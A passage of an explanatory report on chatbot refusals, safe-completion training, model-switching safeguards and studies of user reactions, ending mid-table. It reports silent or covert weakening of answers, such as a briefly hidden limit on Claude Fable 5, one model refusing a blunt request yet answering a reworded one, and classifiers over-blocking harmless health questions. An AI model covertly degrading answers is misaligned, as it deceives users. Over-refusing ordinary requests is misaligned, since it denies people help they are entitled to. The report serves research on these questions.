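# Does replacing harmful chatbot output with safer text change what users do next?

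## Refusal, warning and substitution, and the outcomes that could be measured

Some people ask chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude for harmful material, such as instructions for a weapon, abuse aimed at a classmate, or encouragement to self-harm. The companies that run these chatbots train the large language models behind them to withhold such material. For several years, the models mostly responded to these requests with only a short apology. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began training its models to offer a safer alternative whenever one existed.

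Developers can read the new replies to check whether they are safer, but finding out what users do next is much harder. A user who does not get what they asked for may stop, accept the safer text, reword the request or open a different program. Researchers have so far observed little of this behavior directly.

### Four answers to one question about fireworks

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* starts with the example of a person who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The wording is the same whether the person is preparing a Fourth of July show, doing a school project or trying to build explosives. Specialists call such a request dual-use.

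In a refusal, the chatbot declines the request and offers nothing in its place. In a warning, it tells the user about risks or rules but leaves them free to go on. For example, it might mention burns and licensing laws and then give the electrical specifications anyway. In substitution, it gives the user safer content in place of the harmful content requested. GPT-5, the OpenAI model that introduced the new approach, declined to give the specifications, explained why, listed safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets to consult, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier. Pointing to outside documents is a case of redirection, which sends the user to other material or to a support service. In its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) names "refusal or safe completion" as the exceptions to the general duty to follow instructions. Safe-completion is its training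 method that rewards the most helpful answer possible within safety limits.

The person who reads GPT-5's reply knows that something is missing. In a silent substitution, they would instead receive two paragraphs on how professionals fire a display from a distance, with no figures and no mention that any were left out. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this partial compliance, a general answer that omits the actionable detail without saying so, and describe its effect as an "illusion of compliance". A model can also silently reinterpret a request as a harmless one and answer that instead (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *You Shouldn't Have Asked*). For example, it might answer the firework question with a short lesson on what makes the colours.

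Not all companies accept silent substitution. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is not helping. Claude does not have to give its reasons, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector".

Whether users can tell that something was withheld affects what researchers can conclude when those users stop asking. Users who notice may retry, complain or leave, but those who don't may stop simply because they believe they have the whole answer. In that case, a low rate of repeated requests would be evidence more that the substitution went unnoticed than that users changed their minds.

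Real replies also mix the categories. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, and 77% of the replies did not provide what the prompt asked for. Of those, 55% offered to help with something else and 39% supplied a substantive alternative. A study that counts every declined request as a "refusal" therefore groups bare apologies with many open substitutions.

### Six outcomes, from safer text to less harm

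Suppose a company replaces its refusals of the firework question with open substitution and wants to know whether this worked. It could measure any of the following, in rising order of how much the result would tell it:

1. The text is safer: the reply contains no usable firing figures.
2. The user likes the reply, or rates it as helpful.
3. The user clicks the alternative, such as a link to a safety standard.
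4. The user's next message changes: they ask about licences instead of asking for the figures again.
5. Later behaviour changes: a week on, they have not gone back to the request on this service or any other.
6. Harm outside the service falls: fewer people get hurt.

Most published work on safer replies measures the outcomes at the top of this list. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used a reasoning model to grade replies for safety and helpfulness, based only on the prompt and the reply. A reply can get full marks on both scales even if the user stops reading after the opening apology.

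Ratings capture people's reactions to a reply, but people can be more satisfied with a reply because it is less safe. Zheng and colleagues had 480 participants rate 3,840 exchanges on seven-point scales, and the participants preferred full compliance whatever motive the researchers had assigned to them, even a malicious one. These participants were also reading prepared replies to requests that were not their own, so none of them was denied something they had wanted.

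The click-through rate is the share of people shown a link or advertisement who click it. It records something users do, but it shows their interest only at one moment. A user can open the safety standard, glance at it, and return to the chat to press for the figures.

The user's next message is more direct evidence on the question, but it is easy to misread. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured re-engagement, defined as whether the user sends any further message, even an empty one, after the model's answer. A retry, in which the user repeats or rewords the request, therefore counts as re-engagement, and so does a thank-you. Silence is also ambiguous, since the user may have accepted the reply, lost patience or gone to a competitor. The same problem arises in conversations about harmless topics. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) covers 67 episodes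 in which people consulted a chatbot about something to buy. In 49 of them the user sent no relevant later message, and in the other 18 the messages did not show how the matter ended, so it remained unknown in all 67 whether the user bought anything.

Finally, changing users' behaviour need not reduce harm. Most people who ask about igniting fireworks were never going to injure anyone, so a company could change the habits of thousands of them without changing the number of injuries. Serious harm is also so rare that a study would need an enormous number of users to detect a decrease.

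A user can reach a later outcome on the list without reaching the earlier ones. Someone may dislike the reply, ignore the link and still drop the idea, so poor ratings or few clicks do not prove failure on the later outcomes.

### Who is asking

For borderline requests, Anthropic recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and choosing the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. For research, it helps to sort them into harmless users whose intent is misread, users who are curious or ambivalent, and users who are determined to do harm.

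The volunteer who runs a village display is harmless, but the chatbot misreads the request. Companies sometimes knowingly accept this kind of error. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in late October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would cut practical weapons information for under-18s. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reported that the tighter limits apply even to a question that "appears harmless". When misread users try again, they are often sensibly clarifying their request, and a good substitute would make the retry unnecessary.

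If substitution changes behaviour at all, it probably does so among curious or ambivalent users, such as a teenager who has watched a video and wonders whether what it shows would work at home. He has no plan, so a small obstacle or a more interesting suggestion may be enough to make him drop the idea. A determined user will put effort into reaching a goal and will see the safer text mainly as a sign that the wording of the request failed.

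An average retry rate over all users can hide an increase among those who mean harm. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 users are harmless, 90 are curious and 10 are determined to do harm. When substitution replaces refusal, the number of harmless users who retry falls from 360 to 270, because the safer answer gives more of them what they needed. Eighteen of the curious users retry under either policy. Among the determined users, the number who retry rises from 5 to 10, because a partial answer leads them to think more is available. The overall retry rate still falls from 38.3% to 29.8%, which the company would report as a success.

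In real data, the effect of a refusal does at least depend on the mix of users. Kireyev found that refusals by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, lowered re-engagement by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a pool of conversations selected for risky prompts, with the same version of the model in both. Among the models, the only clearly positive point estimate was for a pool of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations. It came from persistent users who pushed past the refusal, and it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

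### Persistence and displacement

Persistence is how long an effect lasts after the intervention ends. Frey and Rogers (2014), in *Persistence*, describe four ways an effect can last: people form a habit, they change what or how they think, the intervention makes acting easier or harder in future, or something in their surroundings keeps reinforcing the new behaviour. A single chatbot reply seems most likely to work by changing what people think. For example, someone who learns that a display needs a licensed operator can remember it later, whereas a bare refusal teaches them very little.

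There is no good reason to assume that such effects last. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (2025) brings together 87 randomised trials of educational programmes, a field in which many effects fade quickly once the programme stops. A school programme is also much more intensive than a paragraph on a screen. Persistence is harder to test with chatbots because the rule usually stays in force. If a user gives up because every attempt fails, their behaviour has changed under the rule, but researchers would need to observe what they do without it to learn whether the change persists.

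They may also have gone elsewhere. Displacement means that the unwanted behaviour moves to another wording, product or platform instead of stopping. The term comes from the study of crime, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five forms, in which offenders change the time, place, target, method or type of offence. The firework user can try again tomorrow, open a rival chatbot or rephrase the request. Rephrasing can take very little effort. Yuan and colleagues give the example of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, which refused a blunt request for firing details but fully answered a more technical request for the same information.

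The Center calls displacement benign when the relocated behaviour does less harm than the original, and malign when it does more. A user who leaves the chatbot for a supplier's safety manual is of little concern, but one who switches to a model without safeguards may get worse material than the first chatbot would have produced.

Blocked crime is displaced less often than people tend to assume. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports a review of 102 evaluations in which displacement appeared in 26% of the 572 instances where researchers looked for it. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the project did not target. Opportunists tended to stop, while career offenders tended to shift their offending, which fits the division between curious and determined chatbot users.

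The 26% figure is still a poor estimate for chatbots. Offenders prefer nearby places and familiar methods. A shoplifter has to travel to another shop, but a chatbot user can open a second chatbot in a browser tab and type the same sentence. The Center also concedes that displacement may be undetectable when offenders move somewhere that yields no data. Chatbot companies have this problem because each has only its own logs.

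### Randomised comparisons, adjusted logs and plain counts

Suppose the company announces that 700 of 1,000 people who received the safer firework answer never asked for the figures again. Without a control group, the company can't rule out that just as many would have stopped after a plain refusal.

An adjusted comparison of logs uses past conversations to compare users who received different replies to similar requests. Kireyev's version relies on chance in how a model generates text, which means the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts. For the model Koala-13b, the share of users who continued was 21 percentage points lower after a refusal than after other replies. Once Kireyev adjusted for the content and riskiness of the prompts, the gap shrank to about 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Refusals are more common on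 risky prompts, and the people who write those tend to leave early whatever the reply. The adjustment covers only what the analyst has measured, so the estimate will be off if the model reacts to some trick of phrasing that the measurements miss and people who use such tricks are also more persistent.

A randomised comparison removes that worry by letting chance decide who gets which reply. It is a field experiment when the participants are real users of a service. Kireyev explains that companies rarely run one on refusals because they would have to deliberately answer risky requests that they would otherwise decline. Outside firms that build products on someone else's model cannot adjust its refusals at all. Comparing refusal with substitution raises much less ethical concern, because neither group would receive the harmful content.

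Zheng and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, which is a strong design, but their outcome was weak because they measured opinions rather than behaviour. Kireyev observed real behaviour but did not control who was refused, and could see only whether users sent one more message.

### What search engines and social media can add

Constantin reported that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which may or may not include figures on what users do after a limited answer. Such evidence is mostly lacking for chatbots, but it exists for older services. Researchers have counted clicks on advertisements placed beside extremist searches, tracked what people share after a reminder about accuracy, and recorded how many people turn back at an interstitial, a page or pop-up that users must dismiss before reaching the content. In all of these studies, a company puts something between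 people and what they want.

Evidence from search pages only partly carries over to chatbots, because a search page shows its alternative once per search, whereas a chatbot can return to the subject throughout a conversation. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) describes a test built around suicidal thoughts. In 53.6% of its 2,550 conversations, the chatbot renewed its referral to outside help after the topic had changed. The rate was 99.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 1.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The test measured only the chatbots' text, so it does not show whether repeated referrals persuade people or drive them away.

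Rewording also means something different in a chatbot than in a search engine. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that 44.4% of a creative design service's chat users reworded their request, against 33.1% of people who searched its gallery. The searchers were dissatisfied with their results, while the chat users mostly wanted to adjust something the assistant had just made, for instance by asking for a bolder font. An analyst who interpreted rewording in chat as they would in search would count ordinary collaboration as failure. Chat users can also argue, supply context or claim a profession, which would not affect a search engine's results in the same way.

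The largest difference from a search engine is probably that a chatbot writes its content on request. An advertisement beside a search result leaves the result in place, and a warning page leaves the original one click away. A chatbot that substitutes safer text never produces the original. Substitution could therefore be stronger than anything a search engine can do, because the user has nothing to click through to and the safer text can address their stated purpose in detail. It also gives the user a reason to keep rephrasing the request, since different wording might produce the original.

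## How chatbots put safer text in place of harmful text, and what tests of the output show

A company can train a chatbot's model to write safer text, or pass flagged requests to a different model. OpenAI described its training method in detail when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since added automatic switching between models. For a few days in June 2026, Anthropic also weakened some of its model's answers without telling users.

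### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI trained its earlier models to answer a request in full if it looked harmless and to refuse if it looked harmful. Yuan and colleagues instead based training on how much harm the reply could do. A model trained this way depends less on inferring why someone wants to ignite fireworks.

The first of two training stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. To make the examples, OpenAI adds the relevant safety policy to a prompt and instructs a reasoning model to consult it before answering. A second model, also given the policy, discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the new model on the remaining answers, so it has to recall the rules without having them in the prompt.

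The model learns from the examples to choose between three kinds of reply. It answers harmless requests fully. When the policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out the operational detail. When it cannot safely meet any part of the request, it declines, briefly explains why and offers alternatives. A refusal with alternatives is an open substitution, but general guidance is open only if the model mentions that it left something out.

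OpenAI also rewrote its policy on crime. Under the old policy, the model refused anything that came close to advice on wrongdoing. The new threshold is "meaningful facilitation", which is when a reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. If a user asks which strategies work best for car thieves, the model can now give a broad overview of well-known methods. But it should politely refuse a user who says they want to blow up a building, even if the information they ask for is general enough to be allowed otherwise.

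The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the training strengthens whatever scores well. Two automated graders each give an answer a score between 0 and 1, and OpenAI multiplies the scores:

r = h × s

Here r is the reward, h is helpfulness and s is safety. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering relevant alternatives and a clear explanation of the refusal. An answer that fully complies with the policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and borderline cases fall in between. With invented scores, four possible replies to the firework question might compare like this:

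| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the firing figures | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| The method, with a few figures | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Safety standards and a supplier checklist | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |

OpenAI multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, so a seriously unsafe answer scores low however helpful it is. A bare apology is completely safe but so unhelpful that it also scores very low, so training encourages the model to offer a substitute.

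The reward formula has no separate term for whether the chatbot admits leaving something out. The helpfulness grader gives credit for a transparent refusal, but a vague answer that omits the figures without saying so could also score reasonably well as a partial answer. Nothing the user does afterwards affects the reward.

Steering can also produce this kind of reply, without retraining. It adjusts a model's internal activity during writing to push the text in a chosen direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal and steers the model to add an explanation and constructive alternatives, whereas an earlier method, SafeSteer, steers the model towards safe content in place of a refusal. Researchers studying users could use the *ALTSTEER* method to hold the refusal constant and vary only whether an alternative follows it.

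### Safe-completion against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, collecting four replies per prompt from each model. In one comparison, they used two models they had trained identically except for the safety method. In the other, they compared o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two products also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the first comparison is better evidence about the method.

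In the controlled pair, safe-completion improved safety on dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, the two models were about equally safe overall, although the safe-completion model did slightly worse on those about crime. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 points on malicious ones.

The controlled model's largest gain was in helpfulness on malicious prompts, where its safe replies scored more than one point higher on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scoring rules, which give a hard refusal 1, general safety education 2, and concrete alternatives that advance the user's stated goal 3. A model that replaces a hard refusal with general safety advice therefore gains a point even if the advice is of no use to the user.

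The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A user who keeps retrying until the model gives an unsafe reply may therefore get a less harmful one than before.

Yuan and colleagues checked the automated grades by having human reviewers compare pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy.

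| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| Controlled pair: refusal | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |

The reviewers were judging answers to other people's requests, as were the participants who rated partial compliance for Zheng and colleagues.

Results were more mixed for the faster version of GPT-5 that answers most ordinary questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document on the model's tests and safeguards, compares this version with GPT-4o on difficult conversations of several turns. The GPT-5 version did significantly better on violent and non-violent illicit requests, which OpenAI credits to safe-completion. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, though OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity.

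### Sending the request to another model

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a safety router, software that decides which model answers each message in ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the router may switch models mid-chat when the conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). The replacement is a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. Each switch applies to a single message, and ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks.

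The technology news site The Decoder reported that users were not told their messages had been redirected unless they asked. It also reported that one user, in a technical review, found that the router often redirected harmless emotional messages and questions about the chatbot's persona. Some users called the practice patronising.

The router differs from a typical substitution because many of the users it affects had not asked for anything harmful. Someone who describes a bad day may get a more cautious reply without knowing that a different model wrote it. A researcher would need OpenAI's routing records even to know which model the user was responding to.

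Anthropic's fallback is easier to notice. Its Fable models, the most capable it offers to the general public, run behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each request for restricted subjects. When a classifier flags a request in one of the Claude apps, Anthropic normally sends it to an Opus model, usually a less capable one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and its companion article for Opus users, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, give the current settings:

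| Flagged subject | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Development of frontier language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the fallback model until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

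These settings affect how to interpret a retry. Anthropic tells users who switch back to Fable that editing the previous message before retrying "often helps", because the classifiers may otherwise flag the same text again. A user who rewords a flagged request may therefore be following Anthropic's advice, but in a log they would look the same as someone trying to get around the safeguard. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so a user may trigger a fallback with text they never typed and not know what to change.

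Developers who build on Claude through Anthropic's API have to set up fallback themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, once a conversation has fallen back, the system sends later messages straight to the fallback model for about an hour. An analyst who counted only new refusals would therefore see them drop after the first one, even if the user kept asking for the same thing.

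Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, including those about biology, even if the model has not written anything. It does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge is a form of friction, which makes repeated attempts less attractive without forbidding them. Anthropic gives no figures on whether the charge reduces the number of attempts.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

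The system card released with Anthropic's Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 described a safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective by modifying the prompt, steering the model or fine-tuning a small part of it. This safeguard would "not be visible to the user", whereas those for biology and cybersecurity notified the user and switched models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

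This is closer to silent substitution than any other safeguard Anthropic or OpenAI has described here. A researcher could ask for help with a training system, receive a plausible but deliberately weakened design, and spend days on it. The policy also fits poorly with Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic asks the model to make clear where it is not helping.

Critics began to object within hours, and Goldman (2026) quoted several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected mainly to the concentration of power, because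 Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using its models to build competing ones, but calls the secrecy a serious mistake. Willison wanted the company to drop the whole category of refusals.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, announcing that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and apologised. Anthropic kept the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company also defended it on national security grounds, because it did not want adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. His article describes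 the hidden safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, which the original system card had explicitly ruled out. By 11 June Anthropic had rewritten the relevant parts of its *System Card* (2026) to describe the visible fallback.

Anthropic also explained why it had chosen secrecy, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in a second post. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time, whereas it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic's expectation that some users would test where a visible limit began is reasonable for determined users, but the statement gives no evidence for it. The spokesperson also warned that harmless users might see more false positives with the visible safeguard while Anthropic refined its classifiers.

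The episode is good evidence that secrecy can damage trust well beyond the people a safeguard affects. The safeguard involved an estimated 0.03% of traffic, so most of the critics had probably never received a weakened answer. They were reacting to a paragraph in a document, which gave them reason to suspect any disappointing answer on a related subject. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, soon joked that Claude would become "a bit dumb" about the AI side of Alzheimer's research.

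It is much weaker evidence about behaviour. The published complaints do not show how many people cancelled a subscription, moved to another model or reworded a request, and people who complain in public are not typical users. Users whose answers Anthropic had weakened may not have noticed. Even Anthropic's logs would be a poor basis for comparing hidden and visible limits, because the hidden version ran for only a few days and the company suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June after a US government directive, restoring it on 1 July.

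### Harmless health questions during the first four days

*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested the visible fallback during those first few days. The researchers took 500 questions from a public collection of 3,173 consumer health searches, typed each one into a new Claude chat between 9 and 12 June, and recorded whether a notice of a model switch appeared before the answer.

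Fable 5 sent 243 of the 500 questions (48.6%) to its fallback model. It began to answer the other 257, but a safety interruption cut off 21 answers, so only 236 questions (47.2%) got a complete answer from Fable 5. Anthropic had estimated that fallback would affect fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covers every use of the model, and health questions contain unusually many words that a biology classifier might flag.

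The rate varied widely by subject. It was 88.9% for questions about cancer, 79.3% for reproductive health and pregnancy, and 26.3% for mental health. Some of these groups are small, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Fable 5 answered "How can I stop heart palpitations?" but rerouted "Can a heart failure be cured?" It also rerouted a question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips, but answered the same question about high blood pressure.

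The questions in the last pair differ in medical content, and the researchers never reworded a rerouted question to try it again, so the study does not establish that a small change of wording gets a question past the classifier. They used the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which overrepresents some types of question, but reweighting the results to match the full collection gave rates of 47.5% to 48.8%.

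A fallback also differs from a refusal, since Opus 4.8 may have answered many of the 243 questions well. The researchers did not record what it wrote after the switch. When they entered the same questions into Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for comparison, it declined 19% of them outright, and most of those were not ones that Fable 5 had rerouted.

The 48.6% figure describes the first version of the safeguard. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. The 85% figure doesn't directly apply to the 500 health questions, because Anthropic measured it on a different mix of requests.

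The study bears on what users do next mainly by helping to show who encountered the safeguard. If nearly half of ordinary health questions triggered a fallback, a large share of the people who saw the notice that week were probably harmless. Someone who asks whether they can survive ovarian cancer and gets half an answer has good reason to ask again, so a high retry rate in such a group would suggest that the classifier was poorly targeted. Adiniaev and colleagues typed all the questions themselves, and they state that they did not observe what any user did next.

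### Benchmarks for users in crisis or drawn to violence

When someone mentions suicide, a safe reply has to point them to help as well as avoid saying anything harmful. *DistressBench* (2026) tests for this with 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors. Three language models, calibrated against clinicians' ratings on a sample of 75 tasks, score the replies.

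The main finding was a 35.3% gap, across the models, between recognising distress and acting on it by redirecting the user. Even the strongest model failed to offer a suitable resource in 15.9% of the conversations where it had recognised the problem. A benchmark that only counted refusals and harmful statements would have missed these failures. But a model gets credit in *DistressBench* for giving the number of a crisis line, whether or not anyone would call it.

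Tests that simulate longer conversations come closer to showing what users do next because they include the user's replies. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 variants of leading models. In the results, published in August 2026, newer models responded much better to an obvious crisis but still sometimes responded poorly in creative writing and role-play about suicide. Transluce made the simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots for support.

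The Christchurch Call Foundation is developing a similar test for violent extremism with a partner organisation, Digital Public Square. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, link the project to the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, which the attacker allegedly planned with ChatGPT's help. The team first uses open-source research to write opening messages that a person vulnerable to radicalisation might send. A simulated user then talks to the chatbot over several turns, and the team scores the whole conversation against a rubric. The team has the scenarios checked by a panel that includes people who have worked directly with those leaving violent movements, and it judges automated scores against expert ones. Windeler and Rice described the design before any results were available.

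In both projects, the user is simulated. Whether the simulated user calms down after a sympathetic reply or asks again after a refusal reflects how its designers built it. Experts can judge whether a simulated message sounds realistic, but this does not show how often real people would write it after that reply. Finding that out would require comparing the simulated responses with what real users did after similar replies.

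The companies have the data for such a comparison. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI continuously trains the router that chooses between its faster and slower models, using signals that include "when users switch models". OpenAI also compared how much GPT-5 and GPT-4o flattered users in early randomised tests on live ChatGPT traffic. It reported that flattery fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, based on a random sample of replies. A similar test could give some users safe-completion and others plain refusals, and count how many in each group asked for the same thing again.

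## Experiments on how people judge each kind of chatbot answer

Outside researchers have no live traffic for comparing safe-completion with refusal, so they have mostly asked people to rate prepared answers. People in these experiments consistently dislike bare refusals, but their ratings are weak evidence about whether they would ask again.

### Five answers to a harmless-looking question

Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a chatbot's answer from the effect of the user's motive. They used 20 harmless-sounding questions and gave each one two motives. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes either as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or to rework them into something offensive. They kept a motive only if at least five of six annotators agreed on whether it was harmless or malicious.

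GPT-4o then wrote five answers to each question: a direct refusal, an explained refusal, a redirection that declined but offered related information, partial compliance and full compliance.

The 480 US participants each used four mock chatbots covering dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot two questions, one with a harmless motive and one with a malicious one, and rated each answer immediately. Some participants got full answers to their four harmless questions and one of each of the four kinds of refusal to their malicious questions. The rest got the reverse.

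Adding the published effects to the average for full compliance gives these ratings, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Answer | Satisfaction | Frustration | Would use again | Seemed transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.49 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.28 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 3.30 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.24 | 3.58 |
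| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.51 | 2.72 |

Compared with full compliance, direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.41. Frustration rose by 2.85 points after direct refusal and 1.11 after partial compliance. Willingness to use the chatbot again fell by 2.98 points after direct refusal and 1.21 after partial compliance. On all three measures, the negative effect of partial compliance was about 40% as large as that of direct refusal.

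Redirection scored in between, closer to direct refusal and almost the same as an explained refusal. Offering related material seems to have raised the chatbot's score little more than giving a reason for refusing. However, the redirections may have had little substance. The researchers' template for a redirection offers only "general resources" on a safer topic, much less than the supplier checklist GPT-5 offered in the firework example.

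The assigned motive made almost no difference to most ratings. It is doubtful that people with a malicious motive react worse to refusals than people with a harmless one, as Zheng and colleagues report. Their regression includes a term for whether the answer suited the motive, but the answer and the motive already determine that, so the coefficients can't be interpreted separately. Added together, they imply that direct refusals left people with a harmless motive about 0.7 points less satisfied than people with a malicious one. Partial compliance left both groups equally satisfied.

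### The omission that seemed transparent

GPT-4o wrote the partial-compliance answers under instructions to be vague and never mention that it was leaving anything out. Because these answers hid the substitution, their good ratings do not carry over to safe-completion when the model says openly what it is withholding. Redirection is the closest equivalent to an open substitution in this experiment, and people liked it much less.

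Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, although it was the only one of the four restricted answers that hid the restriction. They were rating how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose. Someone who doesn't know the chatbot made such a decision can easily give it a high score.

Participants rated partial compliance 1.34 points lower than full compliance on how far the chatbot had done what they asked, and rated direct refusal 4.18 points lower. Some evidently noticed that the partial answer was thin, so the concealment was not complete. The survey had no question on whether they thought the chatbot was holding something back or was just not very good.

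Participants could also easily overlook the omission because they didn't have to use the answer. One question was how to make a fire without matches. A camper might be satisfied with a general account of friction and dry tinder when reading it at home but much less satisfied when trying to use it in the woods, a difference that ratings taken seconds after reading can't capture.

The questions were mild, which probably made refusals look worse than they would in practice. Participants asked how vaccines work and about the benefits of a balanced diet. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a balanced diet seems broken, whatever the participant has been told to imagine. The researchers also screened every answer, including the full ones, for harmful content, so no refusal withheld anything dangerous.

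Training a model on ratings like these would teach it to hide what it left out. When the study was done, training seems to have had the opposite effect. Zheng and colleagues found that the nine language models they tested used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal, and that six reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial compliance lowest.

### Explanations, and a preference for wrong answers

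An earlier paper also found that people dislike bare refusals. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) ran two studies with about 105 participants, one on requests a model was unable to fulfil and one on requests a policy ruled out. They compared a brief denial with factual, opinionated and diverting ones. People found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style, which is similar to redirection.

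Zheng and colleagues adapted three of their answer types from this work but did not find the same enthusiasm for redirection. Differences in the requests or wording could explain this. Whether people welcome an open alternative probably depends largely on how useful it is, which neither study varied.

Both studies also measured reactions to isolated refusals, but someone who keeps pressing a chatbot will get several. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people judge 18 answers each in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Some participants saw no refusals, some a few and some many. In each refusal, the chatbot said it was unable to answer, and for some participants it added that the information was missing or contradictory. These refusals concerned a lack of knowledge, not safety.

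Explanations made people more satisfied with refusals when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. If the same is true of safety refusals, an explanation may placate someone who is refused once but not someone on a fifth attempt.

Participants were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. People can evidently prefer an answer they partly distrust to no answer. Users who give a vague substitute a good satisfaction score may therefore still doubt it or keep looking for something better.

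### Votes between two answers

Choosing between answers is closer to behaviour than rating them. On the website Chatbot Arena, people type their own request, read answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest with about 88% accuracy.

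| Answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
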